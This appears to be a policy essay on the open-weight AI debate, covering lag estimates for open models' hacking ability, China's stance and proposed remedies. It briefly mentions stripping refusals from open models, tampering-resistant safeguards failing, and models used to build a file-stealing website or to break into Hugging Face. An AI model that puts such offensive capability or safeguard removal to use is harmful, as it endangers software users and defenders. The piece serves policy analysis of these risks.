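Nathan Lambert, whose company had signed the July letter for open weights, replied most directly to the warnings. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos and had been available to download for more than a month, with little public evidence of harm. In his view, those who had warned about such a model had made a testable prediction that was on course to fail. He wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos with open weights in April.

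A few weeks later, a run of serious flaws came to light in widely used software, including the programming platform GitLab, which people called "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert revisited his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He largely stood by it but admitted to being nervous about it. He explained that by "fine" he had meant a turbulent and expensive period in which companies repair their software, and he gave more credit to the safety advocates who had predicted something like that. He still thought others had exaggerated, including the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos.

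The quiet September and the alarming October are both weak evidence of the effect of open weights. Disclosing a flaw is not an attack, and defenders with closed models also find flaws, as Anthropic's programme had shown. Successful attackers may go unnoticed for months and have no reason to reveal which model they used. The same difficulty left the predictions about Llama and phishing unsettled in 2023.

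Lambert also described an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it with the Firefox browser. He used it to show that finding a flaw is only one step, since an attacker still has to get people to visit the site. That is true, but fraudsters persuade people to click on links every day, so the experiment seems to support Anthropic's side at least as well as his.

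### How far behind open models are

The case for treating open models differently depends heavily on how soon they match closed ones. In July, AISI and CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. In October, Epoch AI published Barry's estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days open models had taken to reach scores that closed ones already had. The table gives the results, with CAISI's expressed as the time between release dates.

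| Source | Ability measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Barry | Index of hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Overall ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
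| Raschka | Overall ability | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

AISI's two figures differ because the short tasks each test a particular skill, while the long test requires a model to plan and recover from mistakes to get far. AISI set 70 short tasks and allowed five attempts at each. The long test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thought would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI trusted the long test's result less because it had fewer networks than tasks, and because it couldn't tell whether a model had stalled for lack of hacking skill or for lack of planning.

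Epoch's estimate may be longer partly because it counts back from the date of writing, not from the open model's release. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that the best open model matched the top closed ones of six to seven months ago. If they meant this literally, the matching closed models came out in March or April. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so the gap between releases, which is what AISI measures, would be about four or five months.

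Raschka's three-month estimate is for a newer model and for general ability, so it doesn't contradict the longer estimates for hacking. Open models don't always lag further behind in hacking than in other skills, since CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. A single number for the lag leaves out these differences, as well as the difference between countries. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was almost twice as far behind as its Chinese rival.

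All of these estimates use closed models that companies had released or announced. Companies also have stronger models they haven't released, such as the OpenAI prototype that helped break into Hugging Face, so open models are further behind the best AI in existence than the table suggests. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, and thought it had slightly underestimated them.

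### What a short lag changes

NTIA's 2024 plan was to restrict open models before they matched a dangerous closed one, which depended on open models lagging far behind closed ones. If officials take 15 months to find the danger and make a rule, a lag of three to seven months means the rule arrives eight to twelve months too late. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the plan would probably have failed then too. It could work now only if the government had agreed on thresholds and had legal powers ready before anyone found the danger.

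A short lag also weakens the case for keeping models closed. Withholding a model's weights now keeps its abilities from criminals for months rather than years, and this delay, which AISI calls "preparation time", helps a lot only if defenders use it. Large companies with access to the best closed models can use that time to find and repair flaws in their own software, but a volunteer who maintains a small open-source program may have no such access. Z.ai made this argument for releasing GLM-5.3.

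Opponents of restrictions can use the same figures. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall reports that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that limits on American developers could stop capable models from spreading. If an attacker can download a Chinese model that is three months behind the best, forbidding an American company to publish one that is six months behind protects nobody. The argument fails for an American model that would be better than every open model available. It also depends on what the Chinese government allows.

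### China's mixed signals

Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that people had read too much into one line of President Xi Jinping's July speech when they took his support for openness as a decision to keep releasing open models. Openness was the first of Xi's four principles for AI, but the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and the speech ended with a call for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about openness also dates from a 2017 plan, written before modern language models existed.

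Webster concluded that Beijing hadn't yet decided how to balance openness against security. The government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights at any time but hadn't done so for DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3, so officials presumably considered their risk acceptable. Officials also had reasons to welcome the releases, which win foreign users, help start-ups that are short of chips attract money and staff, and undercut American companies' prices.

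Webster doubted the common prediction that China will close its models once dissidents can use them. The state already monitors the platforms a dissident would need to reach people, and running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thought officials were more likely to change their minds if open models threatened China's own computer systems. Z.ai had warned about GLM-5.3's hacking ability, but Beijing did not stop the company from publishing the model's weights about two weeks after Webster's article.

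If Beijing did close its models, new open ones would come mostly from American and European developers. By Raschka's figures, the best American open model was about six months behind. That decision could therefore lengthen the lag more than most of the measures being discussed in Washington.

### The remedies and who supports them

Amodei's proposal would close the gap in the White House framework, and Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that a developer of open models can fit tests into its schedule. For open models, officials would also need to examine a copy with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. According to Newsroom America, many experts also want staged release, in which a model starts closed and becomes more accessible as evidence of its safety accumulates.

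Support for testing only partly follows the split between safety advocates and accelerationists. The administration wants faster AI development, yet it decided to test the leading closed companies and exempt their open competitors. OpenAI had signed the July letter against restricting open models, but on 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art. Equal testing would also benefit OpenAI and Anthropic commercially, since the framework currently burdens them but not their American open rivals.

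The leading AI companies have asked Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a Manhattan Institute paper by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes giving this safe harbour only to companies that publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. Customers could then plan around American releases, which are now irregular, instead of turning to Chinese models.

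This reverses the usual argument, because companies would have to promise to publish weights instead of asking for permission. It offers safety advocates independent tests and supporters of openness a steady supply of models. With strict evaluators, a company could keep the protection even if its models repeatedly failed, while lenient ones would leave everyone under pressure from the schedule to release a dangerous model on time. The plan also wouldn't cover companies that don't want the protection.

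Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argued that export controls can still work, but only if they are applied at the right points. A Commerce Department order shows why the choice of point matters. It required a licence before any foreigner, inside or outside the United States, could access Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality at login, so in June it switched the models off for everyone.

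The developer of an open model couldn't obey an order like that, so the government has to act earlier, either before the model is published or by controlling the chips developers need for training. Amodei supports chip controls, but they aren't a cause only for safety advocates. They also appeal to politicians who care about China and not at all about AI catastrophe.

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), Hedlin argues against a ban on open models on safety grounds. He thinks that if the United States stopped publishing models, the rest of the world would use Chinese ones with weaker safeguards, and the US government would have less standing to negotiate common rules with China. He compares sharing safety methods with China to US sharing of nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

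He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. It would pay only on delivery and take no stake in the companies. Government agencies would prefer secure American open models where they suited the work. Closed companies would consider selling others the right to train on their models' outputs, a practice called distillation that they now object to.

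Nobody yet knows how to make an open model that stays safe. Newsroom America mentions a recent paper that found no current method can withstand every attempt at tampering. Paying for results is a sensible response, provided that officials can tell when a result has been achieved. Customers would also have to prefer the safer models, and users elsewhere could still download whichever models worked best.

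Hedlin's plan is hard to classify as either safety advocacy or accelerationism. Dean Ball had complained about self-described accelerationists who wanted public money on this scale for open models, and Hedlin asks for it on safety grounds.

On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models, arguing that they lower the cost of AI in many industries (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Software companies buy a great deal of AI, so one would expect them to want this. Their reason has nothing to do with how fast AI should advance or whether it might end in catastrophe.

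Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face suggested to Hall that regulators should examine the whole system around a model, including which files an AI agent may open and whether it runs in an isolated environment. This advice is useful to a company that wants to use a model safely, whether open or closed, but it doesn't stop an attacker, who will give the agent every permission it needs.

In Hall's article, researchers who study the dangers also explain why they value open models. Hanna Foerster, who works on AI security at Cambridge, said that closed companies give special access to some researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Elizabeth Seger, who warned in a 2023 paper that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power.
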